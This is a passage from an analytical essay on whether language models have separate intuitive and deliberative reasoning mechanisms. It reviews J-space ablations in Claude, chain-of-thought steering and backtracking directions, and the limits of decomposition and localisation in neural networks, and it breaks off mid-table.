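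The researchers made the swap only in the question, so Claude could still have taken the language from the passage when continuing it. A second experiment avoids this problem by using 11 passages with lines of similar length. Claude can continue these passages with line breaks in roughly the right places. Number words almost never appeared in the lens during this task. The researchers replaced counts in the forties with counts in the sixties, this time at every position, and this had no effect on where Claude broke the line.

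When the researchers asked Claude how many characters a line contained, numbers did appear in the lens. For one passage, the same swap changed Claude's answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the answer changed from "F" to "S". So Claude can use a line's length without the J-space, but draws on the J-space to state the length or do something unusual with it.

These swaps are better evidence than general damage would be. A shortage of some resource might make Claude vague or wrong about the length of a line, but it wouldn't make Claude's answers follow the number the researchers put in. Claude also did all three tasks almost perfectly before the swap, so the task that survived wasn't the only one it could do well.

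### Emptying the J-space

To find out what Claude can do without the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position in the text. Their light, medium and heavy ablations covered a narrow, medium and wide range of layers. They kept the vectors for any token among the intact model's ten most likely outputs, so as to disrupt its reasoning but not its ability to say the next word.

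Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on the two-step questions from near-perfect to near zero, but it changed predictions of ordinary text much less. The predictions that did change often depended on something the model had to infer, such as the nationality of the botanist a species was named after. The ablated model still wrote plausible but more generic continuations.

The researchers then tested 14 tasks:

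| Effect of ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even when heavy | Multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether sentences are grammatical |
| Well below the level of intact Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, two-step questions, translating, writing sonnets |
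| Much smaller when Claude wrote out its reasoning | School mathematics problems, with and without written steps (two tasks) |

The mathematics result fits the idea that Claude can store intermediate results on the page instead of in the J-space. The rest of the table is harder to interpret as a division between deliberate and automatic tasks. Decoding a cipher takes people time and effort, but a person who knows a piece of trivia usually just remembers it. Exam questions can require careful thought, yet ablation barely affected performance on them.

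Ablation badly damaged performance on the trivia test, TriviaQA. This also conflicts with Anthropic's own summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space, though that may be true of the simplest facts.

### Deliberate, difficult or just wordy?

Difficulty could also explain this result, as it could any single dissociation, because the damaged tasks may just need more of some general resource. Gurnee and colleagues did not match the 14 tasks for difficulty. They tested removing random directions on two-step questions and ordinary text, but for the 14 tasks they give only the intact Haiku 4.5 as a comparison.

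The comparison with Haiku could help test whether a single resource explains the results. On seven tasks, the ablated Sonnet 4.5 did much worse than Haiku. If it did better than Haiku on any of the spared tasks, a single resource could not explain both results, by the same reasoning as for a double dissociation. Sonnet seems likely to have done better on some of them, since a larger model normally does better on exam questions than a smaller one from the same family, but the researchers don't make this argument. The argument would also be imperfect, because Haiku is a separately trained model with its own strengths and not a damaged copy of Sonnet.

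The tasks also differ in whether Claude had to come up with the words itself. It did in all seven tasks that ablation damaged badly, while in all five that ablation spared, it chose between options or copied words from the prompt. Lens vectors represent tendencies to say particular words, so removing them might make words harder to find. The researchers protected the words that Claude was about to say, but perhaps not those it would have needed later in the sentence.

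Trouble finding words can't explain everything. Claude still wrote fluently after the ablation, and a narrower ablation only slightly reduced the quality of its stories. In a separate experiment, Claude chose between A and B after being told whether its last choice had made it happy or sad. Swapping the J-space contents for "repeat" and "switch" reversed its choice, although it had only to pick a letter. A better set of tasks would vary both factors:

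| | Choose an answer | Produce an answer |
|---|---|---|
| More automatic | Classify sentiment (spared) | Continue ordinary text (mostly spared) |
| More deliberate | Judge nonsense syllogisms (not among the 14 tasks) | Decode a cipher (damaged) |

Ablating the J-space should reduce Claude's performance on the syllogisms if the J-space serves deliberation, but have little effect if it mainly helps Claude find specific words. Tasks in all four groups would have to be equally hard for the intact model.

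Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define an automatic task in a language model as one that doesn't need the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space would then be true by definition, so no experiment could test it. They acknowledge that they can't yet predict whether a given task will need the J-space. Psychologists' tests on people could supply such predictions. For example, if people do a task badly under a memory load, Claude should also do it badly without its J-space.

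### The missing reverse dissociation

All these ablations remove the J-space or part of it. The study doesn't report the reverse, an intervention outside the J-space that damages automatic tasks and spares deliberate ones. A good test would be to find and disrupt the representation that controls line breaks, then check whether Claude can still say how long a line is.

However, failing to find a reverse dissociation would be only weak evidence against separate mechanisms. Claude may have to estimate the length automatically before it can put the number into the J-space, in which case disrupting the automatic estimate would damage both tasks. Default-interventionist theories also allow for this asymmetry.

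One experiment comes close to a double dissociation, but within the J-space. The researchers gave Claude sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. They asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. For 63 items on which Claude did both tasks reliably, they removed the lens vector for the implied concept (here, "France") from either the early or late layers of the J-space.

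| Layers changed | Naming the implied concept | Avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Almost unaffected | About five times as many failures |
| Late | Less likely to succeed | Even fewer failures than before |

People find it harder to hold back an obvious answer than to give it, so the early-layer result resembles a loss of deliberate control. Suppressing a different concept from the same category had a significantly smaller effect. The late-layer result is weaker evidence because removing "France" just before Claude answers makes it less likely to say "France", which counts as failure on one task and success on the other. So the two results don't establish separate mechanisms for intuition and deliberation, but the early layers do seem to help Claude override an obvious answer.

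### Is it a working memory?

Dehaene and Naccache call the study a landmark and think the J-space reproduces the division of labour between conscious and unconscious processing in people. Their enthusiasm isn't surprising, since they developed the theory that the study appears to support. But they also raised several doubts, some of which led Anthropic to run new experiments.

The J-space at first seemed to hold too much, because about 25 lens vectors are active at once, while most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. The new experiments suggest that many of these vectors belong to the same idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were in the J-space at any point, and only one or two were in any single layer. When all the words were animals, nearly the whole 80-word list appeared after the first few, including words Claude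 had not yet read. When the category changed, the old words disappeared within a few words. Claude was evidently representing the category rather than remembering 80 separate words.

Dehaene and Naccache also asked whether two tasks would compete for space, as they do in people. The researchers had Claude copy a sentence while thinking about two things. Among the tokens where one of these things appeared in the lens, they measured how often the other appeared too. They compared this with an estimate of how often it would happen if the two tasks did not affect each other.

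| Two things to think about | Appeared together | Expected without interference |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 46% | 53% |
| A concept and the answer to a sum | 9% | 29% |

Two concepts interfered with each other little, if at all, but a concept and a calculation mostly alternated. The answer to the sum also appeared somewhere in 95% of responses when Claude had no second task, but in only 72% when it had one. This is some evidence of a shared limit, which the Dallas experiment didn't provide. But the limit applies at each token, and attention lets Claude retrieve what it computed at earlier tokens. People have no such record, so Claude could spread its reasoning across the text in its context in a way that human working memory doesn't allow.

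One experiment partly answers their doubt about ignition. The researchers blended the input vectors for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]." In early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, they stayed close to those for one country or the other, switching sharply between them as the blend changed. This measurement doesn't use the lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes at the depth where the J-space begins to carry meaningful content. However, activity outside the J-space also switched sharply, only slightly later and less cleanly, so the all-or-nothing switch isn't special to the J-space.

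The evidence for broadcasting is less independent. The feed-forward blocks in the middle of the network amplify lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but one would expect some of this amplification because the lens selects directions that strongly affect later layers. Another experiment provides better evidence. The researchers added a lens vector while Claude was reading a prompt and asked it to identify the injected thought, which it did 54% of the time. Disabling the 1% of attention heads that relay lens vectors most strongly between positions reduced this rate to 9%, while disabling random heads did not lower it.

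Dehaene and Naccache point out that the brain sustains its workspace with loops of activity, while a transformer has no loops within a forward pass. Gurnee and colleagues reply that a stack of layers can imitate a loop for as many steps as there are layers, after which the model has to output text and read it back. This is correct, but it means the J-space can support only a short stretch of unwritten reasoning.

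A preliminary experiment in the commentary tests whether the J-space helps Claude hold on to information over time. Claude reads sequences in which the first word determines the last. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". With the J-space ablated, Claude could still predict the last word when it came right after the first, but not when other words separated them. Human working memory also holds information across such gaps. But prediction gets harder as the gap gets longer, so this experiment needs a control for difficulty as much as the 14 tasks do.

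### Replication outside Anthropic

Outside researchers can't access Claude's internals to repeat these experiments, but they can apply the method to models with public weights, using code Anthropic has released. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on one such model. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes his replication. Claims about deliberation depend most on the ablation experiment with the 14 tasks, so a replication of it would be especially valuable if it added tasks of equal difficulty and removed random directions for comparison.

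## What changes when a model writes out its reasoning?

Many writers treat a model's direct answer as intuition and its chain of thought as deliberation. Written steps give a transformer something a single forward pass lacks, but it is less clear that they add a second kind of processing.

### What each written token adds

Each written token enters the first layer of another forward pass, so the model can take more steps in sequence. With *L* layers and *T* written tokens before the answer, the model can run up to about *L* × (*T* + 1) layer computations one after another.

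The limit on how many layers a model can apply in sequence rises quickly as it writes more tokens. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, report that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has 28 layers, writes about 3,400 tokens per problem on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. That allows about 95,000 layers in sequence, compared with 28 for a single-token answer. The number of useful steps must be far smaller, since many tokens are just connecting words.

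A written token also carries at most about 17 bits of information if the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens (log₂ 150,000 ≈ 17.2), while the residual stream holds thousands of numbers. Later passes can use attention to read the activations of earlier passes, but each layer can read only what those passes had computed by the same depth.

A model can get around this limit by writing a result down. In the earlier two-hop example, "Texas" became available too late for the components that retrieve state capitals. Once the model writes "Texas", the next pass starts with that word, so those components can use it.

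The text also serves as a memory that an experimenter can alter. This memory meets much of Evans and Stanovich's requirement that deliberation use working memory, although human working memory holds only a few items and a chain of thought can hold thousands of tokens. Writing alone does not guarantee their other requirement, cognitive decoupling.

### Which text counts as deliberation?

Researchers differ on whether a short written derivation counts as intuitive or deliberative reasoning. Lin and colleagues count the ordinary chain of thought of a chat model such as GPT-4o as fast, System 1 thinking. They reserve System 2 for long reasoning in which a model plans, checks its results and changes course. Yang, Gao and Wu (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, count any chain of thought as slow thinking.

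Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, define intuitive and deliberative reasoning by the style of the answer. They collected 2,000 questions, each with one answer that follows a mental shortcut ("System 1") and one that avoids it, and adjusted both kinds of answer to nearly the same length (82 and 84 tokens on average). When the question is whether you will ace an interview, the System 1 answer is a confident yes followed by several sentences about communication skills and body language. The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to prefer one style or the other.

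Ziabari and colleagues found that models trained on careful answers did better at arithmetic and symbol manipulation, while models trained on intuitive shortcuts did better at commonsense questions. The two sets of training answers were almost equal in length, so a learned preference for length can't easily explain the difference. But the models trained on careful answers still wrote longer answers on the tests, which gave them more serial steps of computation. The researchers analysed only the responses, and an 80-token answer that sounds intuitive may come from the same processing as one that sounds careful.

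### Do fast and slow prompts separate two mechanisms?

Yang, Gao and Wu gave 15 models multiple-choice questions, once with a prompt for an immediate answer and once with a prompt to reason first. They attribute the accuracy of the immediate answers to knowledge retrieval, and the change in accuracy after reasoning to "reasoning adjustment". They divide this change into wrong answers that become right and right answers that become wrong, and call the second kind overthinking.

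For example, Qwen 7B got 67.8% right with the fast prompt on MMLU, an exam that covers 57 subjects. With the slow prompt it corrected 36.5% of its wrong answers and lost 11.4% of its right ones:

gain = 0.365 × 32.2 − 0.114 × 67.8 = 11.8 − 7.7 ≈ 4.0 points.

Averaged over the models, reasoning added 19.0 points in mathematics but cost 3.0 in political science. Small models lost right answers much more often than large ones. The rate was 52.6% for the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA and 7.2% for the 70-billion-parameter version. (The published row for the reasoning model QwQ 32B gives 10.0 points each for corrections and losses, which is incompatible with its gain of 7.9. Its correction and loss rates imply 12.2 and 4.3.)

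The numbers are useful for describing when chain of thought helps, but using them to separate mechanisms depends on the assumption that a model in slow mode starts from the same quick answer and then adjusts it. A model that instead answered every question twice from scratch, with 35% accuracy and independent attempts, would appear to correct 35% of its wrong answers and overthink 65% of its right ones. LLaMA 1B scored 35.1% with both prompts, and it appeared to correct 29.4% of its wrong answers and overthink 52.6% of its right ones. The fast prompt also does not isolate knowledge, because a model can take a few unwritten steps within a forward pass.

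Yang, Gao and Wu also claim that knowledge retrieval happens in lower layers and reasoning in higher ones. To support this, they compared each layer's activations under the two prompts, using a similarity score called centered kernel alignment. In both models, Qwen 7B and LLaMA 8B, the lower layers stayed similar and the higher layers diverged.

One would expect this pattern even without a separate reasoning mechanism, because the lower layers process the same question under both prompts. The higher layers prepare the next token, which is an answer under one prompt and the start of an explanation under the other. Prompts that asked for the answer in English or in French would probably diverge in the higher layers too. Yang, Gao and Wu didn't change any activations, so they can't tell whether the higher layers do the reasoning.

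### Directions for backtracking and doubt

Reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length, are a better place to look for a mechanism. These models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write long texts in which they often recheck their own results. Developers train them in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. In distillation, the model learns to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model.

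*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with five ordinary models on 100 tasks. The distilled models wrote 27.6 sentences per answer on average, while the ordinary models wrote 14.4. The distilled models also used a larger share of their sentences to express uncertainty and to backtrack, which means abandoning one approach to try another.

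The researchers then had GPT-4o label these behaviours in chains of thought for 500 tasks. For each behaviour, they took the average activation where it occurred and subtracted the average over all the text. In three distilled models, adding the resulting direction made the behaviour more frequent on 50 new tasks, and subtracting it made the behaviour rarer. Their evaluation didn't compare these directions with random ones or measure whether backtracking helps.

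A direction that merely promoted the word "Wait" might pass the same test. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, using a distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B. They built their direction from activations 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking starts, usually around the beginning of the previous sentence. Adding it at layer 10 greatly increased the share of words like "Wait", even though the direction does not raise the scores of "wait" or "but" when it is passed directly to the output stage.

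It also outperformed every baseline tested, including random noise and directions for other kinds of reasoning sentence. Noise still made the model write "Wait" more often, and the text apparently remained coherent. Perhaps the model backtracks when it detects something wrong in its activations, but nobody has tested this explanation.

Ward and colleagues also built a working direction using activations from the base model, the original Llama before any reasoning training. They ran the base model on the reasoning model's texts and averaged its activations in the same way. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, and both made the reasoning model backtrack. Neither had this effect on the base model. So the base model already represented something relevant, and training seems to have connected it to a new behaviour.

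This direction is only part of the mechanism. It is active throughout the text and doesn't reliably predict when the model will backtrack. Ward and colleagues suspect that several such signals combine. They studied only one pair of models.

Confidence may be one of the signals that affect when a model backtracks. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines the points where a model proposes an answer. In the middle of a chain of thought, a word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" follows at least half of the proposals in every model. After a final answer, the rate is about 2% or less. Steering the model along a direction for confidence changes the probability of such a word. The confidence direction is almost perpendicular to a direction for commitment to an answer (average cosine 0.028, maximum 0.122).

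A model's confidence and its commitment to an answer seem to influence backtracking separately. The role of confidence fits De Neys's theory, in which uncertainty starts deliberation, which ends once the uncertainty falls far enough. His theory also requires the uncertainty to come from competing intuitions of similar strength. An experimenter could test this by strengthening one of two competing answers inside the model and measuring whether the model's confidence rises and its backtracking falls.

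### Does training teach the skill or the timing?

Stanovich distinguishes the ability to sustain deliberation from the disposition to begin it. A base model might have the first without the second. Venhoff, Arcuschin and the same colleagues tested this idea in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), using nine pairs of a base model and a reasoning model trained from it. For each pair, they built a hybrid:

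1. Train a very small sparse autoencoder, with 5 to 15 features, on the reasoning model's activations averaged over each sentence. Each feature stands for a kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result.
2. Find a steering vector in the base model for each kind of step. Training adjusts the vectors so that the base model predicts the reasoning model's next token at places where the two models disagree.
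3. Let the base model write a solution. Wherever the reasoning model would have written a different token, use its activations to identify the kind of step, and steer the base model with the matching vector.

They measured how much of the difference between the two models the hybrid recovers:

share recovered = (hybrid − base)/(reasoning model − base).

These are the accuracies on MATH-500 for three reasoning models trained from Qwen2.5-32B:

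| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

The hybrids recovered an average of 76% across three mathematics tests for the four models trained only by reinforcement learning. The paper reports 11% for the distilled models, but its detailed results match that figure only if QwQ-32B is included. The four purely distilled models average about 8%.

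The controls are good. For two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, the full hybrid recovered about 77% on two of the tests. Choosing the kind of step at random reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the base model worse than without steering. Steering at random positions recovered nothing in the smaller model and 28% in the larger one. The vectors were active on only about 5–12% of tokens.

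Still, the title overstates the result. The hybrid uses the reasoning model at every token to find out where that model would have written something else, which is much more help than knowing when to check a result. Small models that had gained little from training also raise the average considerably. Reinforcement learning improved the smallest model by only 9 points on MATH-500, and its hybrid recovered 95% of that gain. For the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, the hybrids recovered 49–60% on the two harder tests.

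Distillation seems to add something that steering can't easily draw out of the base model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the hybrid recovered essentially nothing. This agrees with Ward and colleagues' finding that the direction for backtracking existed in the same base model but didn't make it backtrack. However, Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method of finding vectors may simply work badly for distilled models.

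The models trained by reinforcement learning come closest to the earlier description of a model that lacks only a switch. Such a model should reason correctly once an experimenter activates the right procedure directly, and their base models partly did. But all the tests were mathematical. The procedures were also steps in written text, so the experiment doesn't show whether anything similar happens within a forward pass.

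### Steering between fast and slow

Lin and colleagues shortened a reasoning model's responses by choosing the first word. On MATH-500, the 100 shortest chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B tended to start with "To" or "First", and the 100 longest with "Okay" or "Alright". When the researchers forced the first word to be "To", the model's responses on four benchmarks became 5.4 times shorter on average, and it kept 60% of its accuracy. The same change made a 32-billion-parameter model's responses 3.3 times shorter, and it kept 68% of its accuracy.

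They then collected a short and a long correct solution to each problem, kept only the opening of each solution, and found the direction along which the activations for the two openings differed most consistently. They added this direction to the activations at every token, scaled by a strength *α* that was positive for faster reasoning and negative for slower.

These results are for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems. The model attempted each problem eight times.

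| Condition | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.2% | 10,680 |
| Steered towards fast (*α* = 4) | 60.8% | 8,000 |
| Steered towards slow (*α* = −4) | 73.8% | 14,255 |
| "Wait" added after the solution | 68.3% | 11,323 |
| Speed adjusted to difficulty | 70.7% | 9,323 |

The gains from slower reasoning were smaller elsewhere. Over all models and benchmarks, they averaged between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on the steering strength. In some cases faster reasoning didn't hurt, and QwQ-32B even improved from 65.8% to 67.5% on the 2025 competition when steered towards it. The main comparisons were with other ways of changing text length, not with random directions.

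It is hard to tell whether the direction controls an abrupt switch or a gradual change. Lin and colleagues describe a spectrum of styles as *α* changes, which suggests one graded process. But average accuracy and length can change smoothly even if each answer switches abruptly at its own threshold. Ward and colleagues found that their backtracking direction worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones, which seems slightly more consistent with an abrupt switch. Plotting the change on individual problems at many strengths would help settle this.

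In the last row of the table, a program set the model's speed. At each token, it compared the predictions of some earlier layers with those of the last layer. It treated a large difference as a sign of difficulty and slowed the model when the difference rose well above its recent average. Across all the tests, this raised accuracy by 1.3 points and reduced token use by 8.6%. This shows that adjusting effort helps, but the adjustment came from outside the model.

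Reasoning models seem to adjust their effort without such a program. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote 3.7 times as many tokens per problem on AIME 2024 as on the easier MATH-500. A single forward pass can't adjust its effort this way. But harder problems tend to have longer solutions, so a better measure would be how much the model writes beyond what the solution needs.

### Building System 2 as a second network

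In *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a design in which a base model writes the text and a second network, the coprocessor, is meant to do the deliberating. The coprocessor reads the base model's stored activations and sends back a few vectors, called latents, without writing any words. In the original design, training changed only the coprocessor. Coda-Forno and colleagues also trained both networks together so that the base model could learn to use the latents.

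The crucial control was a single model with equally many extra trainable vectors in its input. They also included Coconut, an earlier method in which a single model feeds its last hidden vector back in as its next input. Coconut therefore gains serial steps without writing words, while the other designs process all their latents together. The following are accuracies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 12 latents:

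| Design | GPT-2 | Qwen-3 (0.6 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| One model with extra vectors | 26.5% | 38.5% |
| Two models, original design | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Two models trained together | 31.5% | 38.6% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | not tested |

The second network added 5 points over the control with GPT-2 and almost nothing with Qwen-3, although it roughly doubled the number of weights. On general language benchmarks, the two-model design had a clear advantage with Qwen-3, averaging 8.7 points. But Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the second network mostly added computing power on the reasoning tests. Coconut's result with GPT-2 suggests that serial steps may matter more than a separate module.

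The latents did not specialise either. After general training, the directions that held 97% of one latent's variance also held, on average, nearly 99% of another's. Penalising this overlap raised accuracy on a number puzzle called Countdown from 51.1% to 62.6% with 16 latents, but it did not consistently improve results on GSM8K and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. These results show that giving a network the role of System 2 doesn't ensure that it learns to deliberate, though the models were very small, so the results don't rule out a better version of the design.

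### Do the written steps cause the answer?

A chain of thought can precede an answer without producing it. The model might have computed the answer beforehand and written the steps as a rationalisation, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59. Or the steps might help only because they allow more forward passes, regardless of their content.

Lin and colleagues' experiments are evidence against both possibilities, at least on hard problems. A model that had always settled on its answer in advance wouldn't lose about a third or more of its accuracy when it had to start with "To". Comparing texts of equal length tests the second possibility. Lin and colleagues stopped normal chains of thought early, at the length the steered model used, and made the model answer at once. The steered model was 8 to 11 points more accurate on average, depending on the strength of steering. Since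 both had written about the same number of tokens, the content seems to matter. However, a model cut off mid-thought is in an unusual situation, and steering changes more than the text.

When Coda-Forno and colleagues gave their models more wordless latents, accuracy on GSM8K stayed roughly flat and sometimes fell, so more room for computation was not enough to improve it. The J-space experiments suggest that Claude uses what it writes, because emptying the J-space harmed its performance in mathematics much less when it wrote out its steps.

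The hybrid models also make it plausible that the written text affects the answer. Steering about 12% of tokens raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21 points. Most of this effect probably came through the words the model then wrote, but attention could also have carried the altered activations into later passes. To separate these effects, an experimenter could paste the hybrid's text, without its last few lines, into the unsteered base model and let that model finish. If the improvement comes through the text, most of it should remain.

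None of these studies ran the most direct test, which is to change one written step and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a model working on the bat-and-ball problem has written "2*x* = 0.10", and the experimenter changes this to "2*x* = 0.30". If the answer depends on this step, it should become 15 cents. If the answer is still 5 cents and the model doesn't comment on the change, the written step was not needed. If the model writes "Wait, that should be 0.10", it has checked the step, which is better evidence of deliberation than following it.

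The result would probably vary with the task. Chain of thought improves many answers in mathematics and greatly reduces belief bias in syllogisms. Yang, Gao and Wu found a small average loss in political science, where the answer may depend on whether the model knows a fact, and written steps can't supply a missing one.

### More of the same, or a different mode?

Sceptics doubt that written reasoning is a separate deliberative process. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) write in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* that a language model's written reasoning is "more of the same generation, not a System 2 that audits it". They ran no experiment to support this claim. They recommend a type of memory hardware for keeping an auditable record, and two of them work for the company that sells the hardware.

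They are right that the same weights produce "10 cents", the algebra that corrects it and the word "Wait" in between. But Chuma and colleagues also draw on the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who think that human reasoning is itself a kind of intuitive inference, applied to reasons. If that is right, people don't have a separate mechanism for checking their intuitions either, so producing both the answer and its correction with the same weights doesn't rule out deliberative reasoning in language models. The sceptic then has to show that nothing in the model evaluates what it has written.

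The opposing view is that a learned mode the model can enter and leave is enough, because neither of Evans and Stanovich's defining features requires separate machinery. A reasoning model stores results in its text, a confidence signal influences whether it reconsiders them, and training can change when it does so. But Evans and Stanovich use "mode" for differences of degree within deliberation. Steering a model from fast to slow might therefore only make casual deliberation more careful, which would leave open whether the model also has an intuitive process.

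If written reasoning only imitates careful work, a model should write "Wait" about as often after a correct step as after a mistake. If the model evaluates its steps, it should backtrack more after mistakes, return to the mistaken step, and leave correct steps alone. How often a model backtracks overall can't decide between these predictions. Adding "Wait" failed to improve accuracy, which shows that prompting a model to reconsider doesn't necessarily make it check its steps.

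An experimenter could insert errors into half of a large set of correct chains of thought and compare how the model continues. They could then ablate the confidence direction, with random directions as a control. If that signal drives the checking, the model should still write fluently and backtrack now and then, but no more often after an inserted error than in the unaltered chains.

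## Why do deep networks resist this kind of explanation?

People usually explain how a machine works by identifying its operations and the parts that carry them out. In *Discovering Complexity*, a study of how scientists discover mechanisms, Bechtel and Richardson (1993) call the first task decomposition and the second localisation. For a language model, decomposition would divide its reasoning into operations such as judging whether a conclusion is believable, working out whether it follows, and choosing between the two verdicts. Localisation would identify the attention heads, feed-forward blocks or directions responsible for each operation.

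Both strategies assume that a system has largely separable parts, which Bechtel and Richardson say is sometimes false. They describe an alternative that explains behaviour by the interactions between many simple components instead of giving each component a function. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that neuroscience already contains explanations that violate both strategies. *The heuristic of decomposition and localization* replies that localisation belongs to a plausible research heuristic. A heuristic can be useful even when it fails, because if researchers can't find a part for an operation, they may have divided the operations wrongly, or the operation may depend on many parts at once.

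### Parts without assigned jobs

An engineer who designs a calculator decides that one circuit will add and another will store numbers. Anyone who later takes the calculator apart can learn from the engineer's plans what each circuit is for.

Nobody writes such plans for a trained network. Training repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. If spreading an operation over a hundred neurons reduces the error as much as putting it in one neuron, the goal of reducing error doesn't favour using one. Training also doesn't prevent a neuron from contributing to several unrelated operations.

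*Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* therefore proposes studying complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, instead of treating them as technical artefacts. Evolution produced hearts and kidneys without a plan, and training can also produce specialised parts, such as the attention head in the chess network that carries information about a later move back to the first. So a network could have separate mechanisms for intuition and deliberation even though nobody planned them, but researchers can't assume that it does.

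### More concepts than dimensions

A layer with 4,096 numbers has only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can represent more concepts than that by giving them directions that overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. This works because only a few of the concepts are active at any one time.

The smallest interesting case has three concepts in two dimensions. Suppose "valid", "believable" and "formally worded" are three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The network adds the arrows for whichever concepts apply. To read a concept, a later layer takes the dot product of the total and that concept's arrow, and replaces negative results with zero.

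| Concepts that apply | Reading for "valid" | Reading for "believable" | Reading for "formally worded" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Valid and believable | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A concept that is active alone can be read out at full strength. When two are active, each reads out at half strength, and when three are active, they cancel out. The individual neurons, which are the plane's two axes, are also hard to interpret. If the arrow for "valid" lies along the first axis, the first neuron has the value 1 for "valid" and −0.5 for each of the other concepts.

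Superposition can make an ablation misleading. Suppose an experimenter removes the "valid" direction from the activation for a believable conclusion, and the reading for "believable" falls from 1 to 0.75. The experimenter might conclude that the network uses validity to judge believability, even though it never did.

In a real model, two concepts can interfere with each other much less, because a space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, so crowding alone is unlikely to explain why the validity and plausibility directions in Qwen2.5-32B had a similarity of around 0.5 or more.

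Sparse autoencoders are the main response to superposition, and they can work well when the data suit them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) generated artificial data with 512 concepts in 256 dimensions, about five of them active at a time. With a suitable penalty and enough features, the autoencoders recovered the concepts almost perfectly. However, the researchers had built the data to contain such concepts and knew what they were, and nobody has a list of the concepts in a language model.

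### Components with several roles

A component can also have different roles in different contexts. For example, the layer-11 head that suppresses a wrong letter in Kim and colleagues' syllogisms could cause a mistake in a text where the right continuation is a repeated letter. Calling the head a logic component would be misleading, even though it is necessary for completing those syllogisms.

*Getting over Atomism* suggests keeping decomposition for networks like this by assigning functions to parts only within a context. Researchers could then say that the head corrects a repetition error in syllogisms of a particular form. This reply is reasonable, but it narrows each finding. To claim that a model has a general mechanism for deliberation, researchers would need to show that the same components perform the same function in logic, arithmetic and planning. They can measure how far a function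 extends by testing the components on new kinds of task without reselecting them.

### When other parts take over

Backup heads, which take over when another head fails, can hide a component's role from an experimenter who ablates components one at a time.

Suppose a main head adds 3 to the logit of the right answer. A backup head adds nothing while the main head is working, but adds 2 if the main head's output is missing.

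| Heads removed | Remaining contribution | Apparent loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| Main head | 2 | 1 |
| Backup head | 3 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 3 |

Removing the heads one at a time gives a combined loss of only 1, which suggests that they matter little, but the model loses 3 when both are removed together. Researchers could avoid this error by testing pairs, but a model with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs, and a component may have more than one backup. Recording how much every other component's output changes after an ablation is a check that takes less computation.

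Compensation matters most for tasks that an ablation appears not to affect. Claude still classified sentiment without its J-space, but this may be because it never used the J-space for that task or because other representations took over. Recording what changed elsewhere in the model would help distinguish these explanations.

### Two algorithms in one network

Even if we know all of a network's activations, more than one explanation may fit them. The function XOR ("exclusive or") is a simple example. It returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A detector of conflict between logic and belief has to compute XOR, with inputs *A* = 1 if the argument is valid and *B* = 1 if its conclusion is believable.

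Two algorithms for XOR are:

1. Check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. Return 1 if the first is true and the second is false.
2. Check whether only *A* is 1 and whether only *B* is 1. Return 1 if either is true.

Now suppose that the last hidden layer of a small network has two units, *u* and *v*, and that the output is (*u* + *v* − 1)/2. The earlier layers produce these values:

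| *A* | *B* | *u* | *v* | Output |
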